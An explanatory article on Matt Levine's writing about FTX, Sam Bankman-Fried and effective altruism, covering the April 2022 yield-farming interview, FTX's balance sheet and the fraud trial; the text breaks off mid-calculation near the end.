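# Matt Levine's Money Stuff on FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried and effective altruism

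## Who is Matt Levine, and what did he make of Bankman-Fried's plan to earn money and give it away?

Matt Levine (born 1978) writes Money Stuff, a finance newsletter that Bloomberg publishes every weekday. In 2022 he began writing about FTX, a crypto exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded in 2019. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Bankman-Fried had said all along that he was making money to give it away. He belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with money and time, and some of his money funded work on pandemics and AI safety. Levine questioned him in public while FTX was still thriving, and later explained how it had failed.

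### Levine and Money Stuff

Levine studied classics at Harvard, taught high-school Latin and then went to Yale Law School. He clerked for a federal appeals court, worked on mergers at the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, and spent four years at Goldman Sachs, where he structured and marketed equity derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of a share. In 2011 he began writing for Dealbreaker, a Wall Street news site, and he moved to Bloomberg in 2013. Money Stuff had about 300,000 subscribers in January 2024.

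A typical Levine column takes a deal or a scandal and works out, with jokes along the way, what each person involved could see and stood to gain. *FTX's Balance Sheet Was Bad* (2022), published three days after the bankruptcy filing, begins with what anyone could deduce without opening the spreadsheet. FTX had sent its balance sheet to possible rescuers, they had all declined, and it had then filed for bankruptcy, so of course the balance sheet was bad. Levine wrote that the file was filled with "the howling of ghosts and the shrieking of tortured souls". Later that week, in *FTX Was Not Very Careful* (2022), he asked readers to imagine starting a giant exchange with some clever college friends after a year or two in finance. He wrote that he did not want to play down the likelihood of fraud and theft, but that FTX's story also read like the one he had asked readers to imagine.

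Levine had written about charity in the same way four years before FTX existed. In June 2015 the hedge-fund manager John Paulson gave $400 million to Harvard's engineering school, the university's largest gift ever, as Lorenzetti reported in *Harvard just got its biggest donation ever* (2015). Harvard was already the richest college in the United States. The journalist Dylan Matthews argued in Vox that the money should have gone to "literally any other charity". Levine quoted him in a column called "Philanthropy and Power", and Philanthropy Daily also took up the argument at the time.

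Paulson called his friend Michael Bloomberg, who owns the company. According to ProPublica, whose reporters described the column without naming its writer, Bloomberg threatened to shut Bloomberg View, part of the company's opinion section. He cooled down over the weekend, and the columnist got a talking-to. The joke relied on a serious claim, that two gifts of the same size can do very different amounts of good. Effective altruists start from the same claim. Levine knew the argument well before he met Bankman-Fried, who said he lived by it, though a borrowed line in one column does not make Levine an effective altruist.

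### Effective altruism and earning to give

Effective altruism owes much to the philosopher Peter Singer, who has argued since the 1970s that if you would ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in a pond, you have just as much of a duty to give money to save a child far away. Two Oxford philosophy students, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, set out to find which charities achieved the most per pound, and founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. Around the same time, two hedge-fund analysts founded GiveWell, which rates charities by cost-effectiveness. GiveWell estimated in 2022 that spending $4,500 on mosquito nets in Africa saves one life, according to FA Mag's *A 30-Year-Old Crypto Billionaire Wants To Give His Fortune Away*, a reprint of a Bloomberg News profile of Bankman-Fried from that spring. Many effective altruists also worry about threats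 that could end humanity, such as engineered diseases and rogue AI, because they think even a small reduction in such a risk could matter to trillions of future people.

Earning to give means taking highly paid work in order to donate much of the income. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, an essay in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan recalled that the movement's careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, raised eyebrows when it advised graduates to become "philanthropic bankers" instead of working for NGOs. MacAskill estimated that a successful banker who gave away half her income could save 10,000 lives over a career. At GiveWell's later figure of $4,500 a life, she would have to donate $45 million and so earn $90 million, which is a great deal even for a banker. Still, the basic comparison between banking and NGO work holds up at far smaller sums. At the same cost per life,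 a trader who donates $100,000 a year would save about 22 lives annually.

Some critics objected that Wall Street adds to inequality and so undoes part of the good the donations do. Srinivasan complained that the movement tries to understand power only in order to align itself with it. MacAskill replied that altruists should not take jobs that harm society, but that much of finance is neutral. His defence therefore depends on the job, and it is harder to make for working at a crypto exchange than for trading bonds.

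Bankman-Fried heard the idea from MacAskill over lunch in 2012, when he was a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He was a vegan and already a utilitarian (someone who judges acts by how much well-being they produce). MacAskill suggested that a person with his mathematical talent might do the most good on Wall Street, and remembered him replying, "Yep, that makes sense." Bankman-Fried then spent three years at Jane Street, a New York trading firm, and gave away about half his salary each year, including to animal-welfare groups. He took the Giving What We Can pledge in 2016, as Rob Wiblin said when introducing him on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He left Jane Street for MacAskill's Centre for Effective Altruism, and around then, in 2017, he noticed something odd about the price of Bitcoin.

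### Alameda and FTX

Bitcoin cost about 10 per cent more in Japan than in the United States. A trader who could buy it in the United States, sell it in Japan and bring the cash home the same day would make 10 per cent a day, which would turn $10,000 into $1 billion in about four months. (The gap in South Korea was 30 per cent, but capital controls kept traders from taking their money out.) Bankman-Fried founded Alameda Research, a crypto trading firm, to make this trade. He recruited Gary Wang, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, all effective altruists, by arguing that they could not earn as much for charity any other way.

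Most of the work was banking. One team spent three hours a day in an American bank making sure that transfers went through, while another waited at the head of the teller line in Japan. At the peak, Alameda moved $15 million a day and made a daily profit of $1.5 million. It made about $20 million within a few weeks, before the price gap closed. Alameda then found other trades. Mispricings were large because ordinary investors were pouring into crypto and few professionals were trading against them. By 2019 the firm was making hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues could have donated this money, but they chose to reinvest it in the business and build an exchange of their own.

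An exchange matches buyers with sellers and holds their money and coins while they trade. FTX opened in May 2019, after four months of coding. It catered to big traders, offering derivatives, tokens with built-in leverage and loans of up to 101 times a customer's collateral. After criticism, it cut that limit to 20 times in 2021. Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX and Alameda, one of the main traders on it, and many customers came because they wanted to trade with Alameda. FTX usually charged a fee of 0.02 per cent, or $9 on a Bitcoin priced at $45,000. Bankman-Fried put the exchange's 2021 revenue at $1.1 billion and its profit at about $350 million, with another $1 billion of profit at Alameda.

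By then he was famous for his philanthropy, though he had yet to do most of the giving he planned. In August 2021 he told Inside Philanthropy, for *A Young Crypto-Billionaire’s Nascent Approach to Giving*, that his fortune was $15 billion and that he wanted to give most of it away. The economist Tyler Cowen, who interviewed him for *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), called him perhaps the leading practitioner of earning money to give it away. Bankman-Fried told Bloomberg News that he had donated $50 million in 2021 and would give at least a few hundred million in 2022. The profile's writer pointed out that he had donated less so far than he had committed to the naming rights of a basketball arena in Miami ($135 million over 19 years) and a Super Bowl advertisement (an estimated $30 million). Bankman-Fried saw no inconsistency, saying that he was investing so that he could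 do more good in the end.

### The question at the Crypto Summit

Levine raised the plan with Bankman-Fried on 19 July 2022, on stage at the Bloomberg Crypto Summit in New York. The two had talked in public before, most notably that April on a podcast about yield farming (transcribed in *Sam Bankman-Fried and Matt Levine on How to Make Money in Crypto*). Yield farmers deposit crypto in a project in return for newly issued tokens. Crypto prices had crashed since the podcast, and FTX and Alameda were bailing out weaker firms. Bankman-Fried told the summit that it was fine to do a "moderately bad" deal to keep the industry healthy, CoinDesk reported in *FTX's Bankman-Fried Says It’s Worth Losing Money to Prop Up Crypto Industry* (2022).

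Levine also suggested to Bankman-Fried that his business consisted of taking money from gamblers, "people who are going to use it poorly", and "funneling" it to "animal charities and pandemic preparedness and Joe Biden". Bankman-Fried had given $5 million to a committee backing Biden in 2020. Levine asked him whether this view was too cynical or not cynical at all. He printed the question in his column after the collapse and recalled it again more than three years later, in *FTX Does Some Effective Altruism* (2026).

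Neither CoinDesk's report nor the highlights in Bloomberg Live's *Bloomberg Crypto Summit* (2022) include Bankman-Fried's answer. His closest response came a few months earlier, when the writer of a Bloomberg News profile raised crypto's record of scams, ransomware and wasted energy. He said that FTX ran an honest market, checked its customers' backgrounds and bought carbon credits to offset its emissions. He was defending the business as clean, whereas Levine had asked something closer to whether a somewhat dirty business is worth running if the charities gain enough.

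The reasoning behind the question is stronger than its tone suggests. Levine said in Columbia Law School's *Crypto in Crisis* (2023) that most of what crypto trades is "gambling contracts". If people will gamble on tokens whatever anyone does, some exchange will collect the fees. If that exchange's owner spends them on mosquito nets and a rival would have bought a yacht, the world is better off and the gamblers are no worse off. While the Bloomberg News writer watched Bankman-Fried take one nap, customers traded about $500 million and FTX earned around $100,000, enough to save those 22 lives.

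A little algebra shows what the argument needs. For each dollar of fees, let *d* be the share that reaches a charity, *b* the good that the charity does with a dollar, *a* the good that the trader would have got from keeping it, and *h* the harm that the trading itself does. The transfer improves the world if

*d* × *b* > *a* + *h*

On the 2021 figures, running FTX used about two thirds of its revenue, so *d* could not have been more than about 0.32 even if all the profit had gone to charity. If the trading did no harm, the charity would then have to do a little over three times as much good with a dollar as the trader would. Effective altruists would expect a good charity to easily exceed that. But Bankman-Fried gave $50 million that year, less than 5 per cent of FTX's revenue. At that rate the charity would have to do 22 times as much good, so the case for the business in 2022 depended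 mostly on donations he had not yet made.

It also matters how small *h* is. Levine takes the gambling as given when he writes of people "who are going to use it poorly", but FTX was paying the quarterback Tom Brady and the comedian Larry David to bring in new customers, some of whom would presumably have left their money in the bank. Customers could also lose far more than the fee. Someone who put up $100 and borrowed the maximum under the old limit held a position of about $10,000 and paid about $2 in fees, and a 1 per cent fall in the price wiped out the whole $100. Other traders gained what these customers lost, but a good part of the money could be expected to go from amateurs to professionals such as Alameda. It is therefore not obvious that the job met MacAskill's condition that it should do no harm.

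Levine was also assuming that FTX and Alameda earned their money honestly, from fees and from spreads, the small gap between a trading firm's buying and selling prices. Even then, there were reasons to doubt this. Gary Gensler, chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said that crypto was "rife with fraud, scams, and abuse", and many of the bets on FTX would have been illegal if Bankman-Fried had offered them from California. Bankman-Fried was lobbying in Washington for rules that would let him offer more of them in the United States, and he had given the legal maximum to about a dozen members of Congress, which makes it hard to count his political money as charity.

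The assumption that failed outright was that customers' deposits stayed where customers had put them, which hardly anyone in the room would have thought to state. An exchange can charge gamblers two basis points and its owner can give the profits away, but taking their deposits is stealing, whatever the money is used for. Bankman-Fried said at the same session that FTX did not let its users' accounts go negative, according to a copy of Bloomberg's live blog in Gunnar's mailing-list post *FBI, what on Earth was happening back in 2022*. Fortune (2023) reported that three of his closest colleagues testified at his trial that he had directed changes that let Alameda's account go negative. By then, Levine had conceded that his question might not have been cynical enough.

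## What did Bankman-Fried tell Levine about yield farming in April 2022?

Three months before Levine asked at the Crypto Summit whether he was being too cynical, Bankman-Fried gave him a more cynical account of crypto than Levine's own. Both were guests on Odd Lots, a Bloomberg podcast hosted by Joe Weisenthal and Tracy Alloway. The episode, released on 25 April 2022, was about how professionals made money in crypto now that the easy trades had gone. Bankman-Fried estimated that a firm earning 0.01% on $50 billion of trades a day could still make about $1.5 billion a year. But he thought sophisticated firms might have made more from yield farming, perhaps $5 billion a year between them.

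Levine asked Bankman-Fried for an intuitive explanation of yield farming. Levine's own was that farmers were in effect selling puts, contracts that pay the buyer when a price falls. A put seller collects a steady premium and occasionally takes a large loss, so on this view the yield is payment for bearing risk. Bankman-Fried explained the yield without relying on a risk premium.

### The box

Yield farming is part of decentralised finance (DeFi), in which blockchain programs called protocols do the work of a bank or an exchange. Bankman-Fried asked his listeners to imagine a company that builds a box. The company probably presents it as a protocol that will replace the big banks, but he told them to pretend that the box does nothing. You can put ether (a major cryptocurrency) into the box, get an IOU, and later swap the IOU for your ether.

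The company then creates a token, X. Holders of X can vote on what to do with any profits from the box, though nobody has explained why there would be any. The company gives away half or two thirds of the tokens, a little each day, to whoever has money in the box. Bankman-Fried supposed that X had a market capitalisation of $20 million. Levine interrupted to say it should be zero from first principles. Bankman-Fried called the objection reasonable and suggested $180 instead, for the five minutes it takes to make such a token. In practice, he said, people on Twitter would decide that the token might be cool and it would be worth $20 million, and Levine agreed.

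X can have a market value of $20 million without anyone having spent that much on it. Bankman-Fried mentioned that the company could keep the float, the part of the supply that trades, very low. If 1 per cent of the tokens sell for $200,000, for example, the whole supply is valued at $20 million at that price.

Bankman-Fried next supposed that the box held $100 million and that depositors would receive $16 million of X a year, a return of 16 per cent. That attracts more money, until the box holds $200 million. Traders notice that the deposits are ten times the token's market capitalisation, when the usual ratio is about one to one, and decide that X is too cheap. They bid its market capitalisation up to $130 million. Bankman-Fried put the new yield at 60 per cent, so "the smart money" puts in another $300 million, the cycle repeats, "and then it goes to infinity. And then everyone makes money."

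His numbers roughly work. If *s* is the share of all tokens that the box gives away in a year, *M* the token's market capitalisation and *D* the deposits, then

yield = *s* × *M* / *D*

If $16 million of a $20 million token is paid out each year, *s* is 80 per cent. Bankman-Fried had just said half or two thirds, but he was making up the figures as he went. Once X reaches $130 million, the same tokens are worth $104 million a year.

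| Deposits | Market capitalisation of X | Value of X given away in a year | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $20 million | $16 million | 16% |
| $200 million | $20 million | $16 million | 8% |
| $200 million | $130 million | $104 million | 52% |
| $500 million | $130 million | $104 million | 21% |
| $500 million | $325 million | $260 million | 52% |

So the yield was 52 per cent, not quite 60. More importantly, new deposits lower the yield because more people share the same tokens, and only a higher token price can raise it again. After the extra $300 million arrives, X has to rise two and a half times to restore the 52 per cent. Traders who price the token by the size of the deposits will bid the price up. If they always make *M* equal to *D*, the yield stays at 80 per cent however much money comes in, so there is always a reason to deposit more.

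However, all of this yield is in X tokens. A depositor who wants dollars has to sell the tokens to someone, and in the third line of the table the depositors together would have to sell $104 million of them a year. The box earns nothing, so buyers can only be hoping to farm, to vote on profits that do not exist, or to resell the tokens later.

### The Ponzi business

Levine replied that he thought of himself as "like a fairly cynical person", but that Bankman-Fried's explanation was far more cynical than his own. He summed up Bankman-Fried's attitude as "I'm in the Ponzi business and it's pretty good". The word "Ponzi" was Levine's, though people often remember the line as a confession by Bankman-Fried. Weisenthal added that the story had never needed an economic purpose. Bankman-Fried called this a pretty reasonable response with a "depressing amount of validity".

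A Ponzi scheme pays early investors with later investors' deposits and pretends the money is profit. Strictly, the box does not do this, because the ether stays inside and its owners can take it out. The losers are those still holding X when the price falls. David Gerard, a writer critical of crypto, conceded that "to be super-generous" the scheme was more of a bubble than a Ponzi. Readers of Slashdot, a technology news site, argued about this under *FTX CEO Sam Bankman-Fried Says Likening Crypto Yield Farming To Ponzi Scheme*. One said that issuing coins had nothing to do with paying old investors from new money, and another said it was exactly that. The second reader was right about the economics, because farmers can sell their tokens for dollars only while people are still bringing in new dollars to buy them.

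Levine then asked whether any of it could last. Bankman-Fried conceded that the box was "worth zero obviously". But he said that if everyone priced the token at a billion dollars, its owner could deposit it with a lending protocol, borrow dollars against it, and never repay the loan.

If you own tokens with a market price of $30 million and the protocol will lend you two thirds of that, you can borrow $20 million. If you think the tokens are worth less than $20 million, you are better off keeping the dollars and letting the lender keep the tokens. You have, in effect, sold the tokens for $20 million without finding a buyer. The loss falls on whoever supplied the dollars. A lender normally protects itself by selling the collateral when its price starts to fall, but with a low float there may be few buyers, and selling $30 million of tokens would itself crash the price. Bankman-Fried described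 this as a way in which the token's value was "real monetizable stuff in some senses".

He also asked how anyone who insisted that the token was worthless could be right if the world never came to agree with them. He told Alloway that some assets have a price because they produce cash, and an investor like Warren Buffett will buy them if they get too cheap. Others, like the joke cryptocurrency Dogecoin, have a price because people find them funny, and he said that anyone who had bet against those in recent years had lost everything. He added that shares in the video-game retailer GameStop had behaved in much the same way.

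Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried Described Yield Farming and Left Matt Levine Stunned* concluded that DeFi might resemble Bitcoin more than many people thought, with a value that comes from collective agreement. Levine had given a good reason on the podcast to distinguish the two. Many people believe in Bitcoin as a store of value, and that belief can keep its price up. Nobody is attached to Box X, whose depositors came for the yield and will leave when another box pays more.

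Bankman-Fried accepted that many yield farming projects end when people decide that they are "yesterday's lame box" and move on to the next one. But he said he had been a little facetious, because the largest projects do something. He named Uniswap, where people trade tokens without a central exchange, and Aave and Compound, which make loans. Their token giveaways begin as a sideshow to a real product, but sometimes take over. He also estimated that average farming yields had fallen to between 5 and 10 per cent.

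He compared these projects to food-delivery companies. Some of those companies lost money on every order, so the pandemic brought them more business and bigger losses. Venture capitalists kept funding them because revenue was growing. The companies hoped to outlast their competitors and have a real business six years later. Their losses were in effect an advertising budget, as were the free tokens the projects gave away.

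The comparison works for a lending protocol, which needs deposits before it can lend and might keep some customers once the free tokens stop. It fails for a box that does nothing, because there is no business to develop. In CoinDesk's newsletter for professional investors, George Kaloudis pointed to another difference. Ordinary venture capitalists tie up their money for five to ten years and get paid only if the company grows. Token investors can sometimes sell within months, so they have much less reason to care whether the product ever works.

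### How people heard it

The interview immediately drew strong reactions. Molly White, who catalogues crypto's failures, wrote in *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried tries to explain yield farming* that Bankman-Fried had simply described a Ponzi scheme. On the finance blog Naked Capitalism, Lambert Strether used the interview to explain "one simple form of fraud". Kaloudis, a bitcoiner, called Bankman-Fried's explanation a scathing take he would have expected only from yield farming's harshest critics, and advised investors to be careful.

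Within days, Bankman-Fried qualified his remarks, writing on Twitter that the box was a toy model of yield farming "if you remove all useful parts of the protocol". Gerard replied that a huge number of projects worked exactly like the toy model. Bankman-Fried also gave an interview to The Information, a technology news site, in Nassau, where he was about to host a conference that he hoped would help make crypto respectable.

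Hardly anyone took the episode as a reason to distrust FTX, and some people, including Levine, came away liking it more. He wrote after the collapse that he had left the conversation "bullish on FTX and Bankman-Fried", because he thought an exchange should be run by a clear-eyed trader who matches buyers with sellers and takes a fee, and a true believer in crypto would have worried him more.

The political writer Matthew Yglesias had made the same judgement, and revisited it that November in *Some thoughts on the FTX collapse*. Yglesias agreed with many of Bankman-Fried's causes and had argued in public that his altruism was sincere. He had also turned down an offer to write for a publication that Bankman-Fried wanted to start. Crypto lobbyists who called crypto wonderful had never convinced him, but the Levine interview "made SBF sound sensible". Yglesias had thought of FTX as a shop selling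 shovels in a gold rush, which makes money whether or not there is any gold. In hindsight he saw a flaw in this view, because Bankman-Fried was telling sceptics like him that he was no fanatic while FTX's advertising relied on persuading other people that the gold was there. Yglesias admitted that he had never seriously considered that Bankman-Fried might steal his customers' money.

### Was it a warning?

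After the bankruptcy, many people decided that the April conversation had been a confession. The blog Eschaton (2022) quoted an article which argued that investors had no excuse, because Bankman-Fried "wasn't shy about what he was doing". Odd Lots itself wrote in its notes to *Matt Levine on the Collapse of FTX and Alameda* that the conversation looked "more and more like a huge red flag". Full Stack Economics' *Sam Bankman-Fried's infamous analogy for yield farming helps explain the tech boom* said it was understandable that people heard a confession, but argued that he had been making a broader point about speculation, which also applied to the technology start-ups of the late 2010s.

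Bankman-Fried's description of yield farming was a good warning about other people's tokens. Later in the episode, Weisenthal asked about TerraUSD, a cryptocurrency that its makers promised to keep at one dollar without holding a dollar for each coin. Bankman-Fried said he had some sympathy with critics who called such schemes perpetual motion machines, and that everyone knew what would happen in a big market move to a coin backed by volatile assets. TerraUSD collapsed the following month. A listener who had sold TerraUSD and stayed out of yield farming because of the episode would have done well.

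Bankman-Fried's description of yield farming was much weaker evidence that FTX was taking customers' deposits. An honest exchange owner with a low opinion of tokens would have said much the same, and would have had a motive to, since DeFi protocols compete with exchanges like FTX. He had also aired similar views publicly a month earlier, telling Tyler Cowen in *My Conversation with the excellent Sam Bankman-Fried* that most crypto assets had no rational theory of their price and that Dogecoin did away with the pretence of one. The useless box he described also returned depositors' ether when they asked for it, whereas FTX failed to return its customers' deposits in November.

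Much of the damage also had not happened yet. *Annotated*, White's commentary on Bankman-Fried's account of the collapse, quotes a complaint by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which alleged that Alameda "greatly increased" its use of FTX customers' money in about May or June 2022, when its lenders wanted their loans back. That wording implies that Alameda was already using some of the money, but nobody could have learned this from the podcast. Few people were looking for it, either. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread called *how could we have avoided this*, a commenter cited a forecast from early 2022 in which about 40 people on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year at 1 per cent.

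The episode showed how Bankman-Fried thought about an asset with no income behind it. He believed that the box was worth nothing, but that its token could count as wealth as long as the price held and somebody would lend against it. He showed no particular concern for the lender. Levine told Odd Lots in November that he had taken Bankman-Fried for "a market structure guy", who need not vouch for what he trades. That is reasonable for an exchange that only collects fees, but FTX also lent to its customers against collateral, and its owner had a trading firm, Alameda, that could borrow. The useful questions in April would have been which tokens FTX accepted as collateral, at what price, and how many of them belonged to Alameda. Serum, one of the tokens that later filled FTX's balance sheet, had a small float, a large paper value and very few possible buyers.

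## How did Levine explain the missing money and the fraud case?

At the start of November 2022, CoinDesk published a story about Alameda's balance sheet that gave outsiders their first good look at the firm's tokens. Alameda held a large amount of FTT, a token that FTX had created. On 6 November Changpeng Zhao, who ran the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its FTT. Sixteen minutes later Caroline Ellison, by then Alameda's chief executive, offered to buy it. Customers withdrew about $5 billion that day. Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that FTX was fine, and on 8 November he announced that Binance had signed a letter of intent to buy FTX. Binance pulled out the next day, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

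Levine went back on the Odd Lots podcast a few days later. In the *Transcript*, he gives a short explanation but warns that much was still unclear. Alameda had made bad bets. Probably at some point over the summer, FTX had started sending it customers' money, which Alameda passed on to its own lenders or lost. When customers asked for their money back, FTX did not have it.

### A loan secured on the lender's own token

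Levine compared FTT to a share in FTX, because its price was a bet on the exchange's future income. He guessed that Alameda had used FTT as collateral for loans from FTX, possibly loans of customers' money. An inflated price for FTT would have let FTX tell its auditors, its junior employees and itself that it had received fair value in return.

In a column that month, he imagined someone asking an investment bank for $1 billion and offering $2 billion of the bank's own stock as collateral. He called this "very dark magic" and said the bank would refuse. The problem is called wrong-way risk, where the collateral loses value in the same events that make the lender need it.

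Suppose an exchange owes its customers $5 billion. It has $4 billion in cash and Bitcoin, and it has lent the other $1 billion to a trading firm against $2 billion of the exchange's own token. The loan looks very safe. Then a rumour spreads that the exchange is in trouble, and the token falls by 80 per cent. The collateral is now worth $400 million, so if the trading firm cannot repay, the exchange is $600 million short. The exchange is now in trouble because of the rumour. More customers leave, the token falls further, and selling the collateral would push the price down again. If the firm had put up $2 billion of Bitcoin instead, a rumour about one exchange would hardly have changed the collateral's value.

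Ellison was presumably so quick to offer to buy Binance's tokens because Alameda had to support the price of its own collateral, even though it was short of cash.

### The balance sheet

Bankman-Fried spent that week looking for a rescuer, and sent possible investors a spreadsheet of FTX's assets and liabilities as of 10 November. The Financial Times obtained the spreadsheet, and Levine went through its figures in *FTX's Balance Sheet Was Bad*. The blogger petrea_mitchell quoted a long passage from Levine's article.

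| Entry | Amount |
|---|---|
| Liquid assets | $0.9 billion |
| Less liquid assets (crypto tokens) | $5.5 billion |
| Illiquid assets (stakes in private companies) | $3.2 billion |
| Total assets | $9.6 billion |
| Liabilities | $8.9 billion |
| Assets minus liabilities | $0.7 billion |
| "Hidden, poorly internally labeled" account | minus $8 billion |

Even without the last line, FTX could pay only about 10 cents on the dollar immediately. If customers had kept withdrawing as fast as they did on 6 November, the liquid assets would have lasted a little over four hours. More than half of those assets were shares in the trading app Robinhood, and the shares belonged to a separate Bankman-Fried company that was not part of the bankruptcy. FTX owed customers $1.4 billion in Bitcoin but listed no Bitcoin among its assets.

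The surplus of $0.7 billion depended on the tokens. Even if the private stakes were worth their full $3.2 billion, FTX still needed $4.8 billion from tokens it listed at $5.5 billion, or 87 per cent of their listed value. Nobody could have sold them for that. Levine told Odd Lots that perhaps only Alameda was trading Serum's small float, and that he found it very hard to imagine anyone paying the roughly $2 billion that FTX said its Serum was worth.

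Levine started that column with Serum, but Serum's collapse cannot explain where the customers' cash went. FTX and Alameda had helped create Serum at almost no cost. When the tokens fell from $2 billion to next to nothing, FTX became poorer on paper, but no cash had gone into most of them. If FTX had instead spent $2 billion of deposits on Bitcoin and the price had collapsed, the loss would account for the money. Customers had paid in real dollars and Bitcoin, which must have gone somewhere else. The tokens mattered because they made it look reasonable to lend that money out.

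Ellison later testified that customers' assets had funded Alameda's trading, venture investments, political donations, loans to insiders and repayments to Alameda's lenders. Her evidence is summarized in *Caroline Ellison Testimony & Transcripts*, on the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive, a website that publishes the trial transcript. FTX's general counsel, Can Sun, described a spreadsheet of $2.17 billion in documented insider loans, according to the archive's *Can Sun Testimony & Transcripts*. One loan to Bankman-Fried was for $369,667,182.50.

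The hidden account baffled Levine. He did not think you were supposed to subtract it from the total, and joked that the result of doing arithmetic with such a number "is not a number; it is prison". The trial offered a likely explanation. FTX had trouble getting a bank account at first, so customers wired dollars to accounts Alameda controlled, and FTX kept an internal record of what Alameda owed. Adam Yedidia, an FTX developer, testified that after programmers fixed a bug in that record, the debt came to about $8 billion, according to the archive's *Adam Yedidia* page.

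On 17 November, Levine wrote about clever friends who had decent financial intuitions and good ideas about what to trade, but too little experience. Inexperience could explain carelessness such as losing track of $8 billion, or a spreadsheet that came with a warning about possible typos, but not everything that witnesses described. Ellison said she prepared alternative balance sheets for Alameda's lenders, and that Bankman-Fried picked one that concealed roughly $10 billion borrowed from FTX's customers. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, said he had refused to backdate transfers of Serum that would have counted as collateral. He admitted making other backdated entries, which lifted FTX's reported revenue for 2021 above $1 billion, according to the archive's *Nishad Singh Testimony & Transcripts*. The $1.1 billion that Bankman-Fried had quoted to the press was therefore probably too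 high.

### Default or theft?

On the podcast in November, Weisenthal asked whether there was a better version of the story than the one in the news. Levine said you could argue that crypto exchanges lend to their customers, that Alameda was a customer, and that FTX had lost money on a possibly biased decision to lend to it. But he thought the facts looked worse, because FTX's terms of service barred it from using customers' crypto for its own purposes, and Bankman-Fried had tweeted that FTX did not invest customers' deposits even in US government bonds.

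*SBF's Defense Will Be Tough* (Levine, 2023), published the day before the trial began on 3 October 2023, summarised the charges with little sympathy for Bankman-Fried. In Levine's summary, Alameda had "secretly" taken customers' money to gamble on tokens and make "weird illiquid venture investments", and a lot more seemed to have gone on donations, celebrity endorsements and property in the Bahamas.

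Later that month he argued that the simple story, in which Bankman-Fried stole deposits and gave them to Alameda, was "not exactly right". FTX owed its customers money rather than holding each customer's deposit separately. Alameda owed FTX money and could not pay. A shortfall like this can arise legally. Suppose a trader puts up $10 and bets that the price of a metal will not rise, and it rises by $100. The trader owes $100 to the people on the other side of the bet but has only $10, so the exchange has to find the other $90 or pay the winners less, though nobody has stolen anything. Levine had often pointed out that something like this happened in the London nickel market in 2022.

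Exchanges try to prevent customer defaults by closing a trader's position before the losses exceed the collateral. FTX advertised software that did this automatically, and Weisenthal said that professional traders had liked it very much. Bankman-Fried had also written in 2019 that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's", but Alameda was exempt from automatic closing. In Levine's view, the prosecution therefore had to prove lies. A customer's default was not a crime, but telling people that such a default was impossible while secretly allowing it was fraud.

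Some effective altruists following the trial thought Levine's explanation was much too kind. He had written that traders like Alameda could borrow from FTX "in the ordinary course of business", based on their crypto positions. Gary Wang, who wrote much of FTX's code, testified that the code gave Alameda exceptional access to customers' funds. A setting called "allow negative" let Alameda's balance fall below zero, and no other customer could borrow nearly as much. An accounting professor told the jury that Alameda's exempt accounts had a negative balance from January 2021 until the collapse, eventually by more than $10 billion. Since 2021 was a boom year for crypto, it is hard to believe that the debt began when the market turned against an ordinary borrower.

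The customers' dollars are a bigger problem for Levine's account, because a firm that receives money on behalf of an exchange and then spends it has not taken out a loan against its crypto. Ellison said that Alameda obtained about $14 billion of customers' assets, some of which it repaid. Part came through its special access to FTX, and part came from deposits that customers had wired to bank accounts Alameda controlled. Ellison told the court that she was guilty because Alameda "took several billions of dollars from FTX customers" and invested the money.

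On 7 November 2022, days before the bankruptcy, FTX's lawyer, Sun, saw a spreadsheet showing that FTX was $7 billion short of what it needed to meet withdrawals. Bankman-Fried asked him for possible legal justifications, and Sun considered the innocent explanation that customers had agreed to lend the money through FTX's margin programme. He resigned the next day, and later testified that this explanation did not fit the facts as he knew them. He also said that the assets belonged to the customers under the terms of service, which contradicts Levine's statement that an FTX balance was just money that FTX owed you. In cross-examination, the defence challenged his reading of those terms, and he conceded that he had relied on colleagues without checking the accounts himself.

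Much still supports Levine's reading. Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with fraud, which requires deception, so proof that the money was gone would not have been enough to convict him. The secret exemption also fits the theory, because it made FTX's public statements false. Levine was right that a futures exchange can fail its customers without anyone touching their deposits, a possibility that most news reports left out.

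Levine mistakenly looked for the lie mainly in what FTX said about its risk controls. Fraud in American law also covers secretly using property that someone has entrusted to you. A garage that rents out a customer's car over the weekend has cheated the customer, even if the repair contract never mentions renting. In 2026 the appeals court said that fraud consists of using a material misstatement to get someone's money, as Levine had argued, but it also held that FTX's customers "were defrauded as soon as Bankman-Fried transferred their money" to Alameda, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). On that view, the crime was complete long before Alameda defaulted.

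### The verdict and the coin flip

Bankman-Fried testified in his own defence. According to the archive's *Samuel Bankman-Fried* page, he denied fraud, admitted that FTX had managed risk badly, and said the $8 billion balance had surprised him. On 2 November 2023 the jury found him guilty on all seven counts.

Four days later, in *The SBF Case Was Easy*, Levine (2023) wrote that he was probably the person in the world "most susceptible" to the defence that "actually it's complicated". He loved things to be complicated, had a robust sense of humour about crypto fraud, and had met Bankman-Fried and liked him. He had also found Bankman-Fried's arguments for automatic, real-time margining of futures compelling. FTX had exempted Alameda from the same kind of software that these arguments supported. Levine's sympathies give some weight to his view that the case was easy, although he already knew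 the verdict.

Ellison also testified about Bankman-Fried's philosophy. She said he talked about being willing to flip a coin that might destroy the world, as long as winning would make the world more than twice as good. He had said much the same in public. Cowen reprinted an exchange from their 2022 interview in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. He offered Bankman-Fried a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears, and asked if he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried accepted after some caveats about whether the two Earths would interact.

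The expected value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. One round of Cowen's game is worth 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths, slightly better than the one you already have. After *n* rounds,

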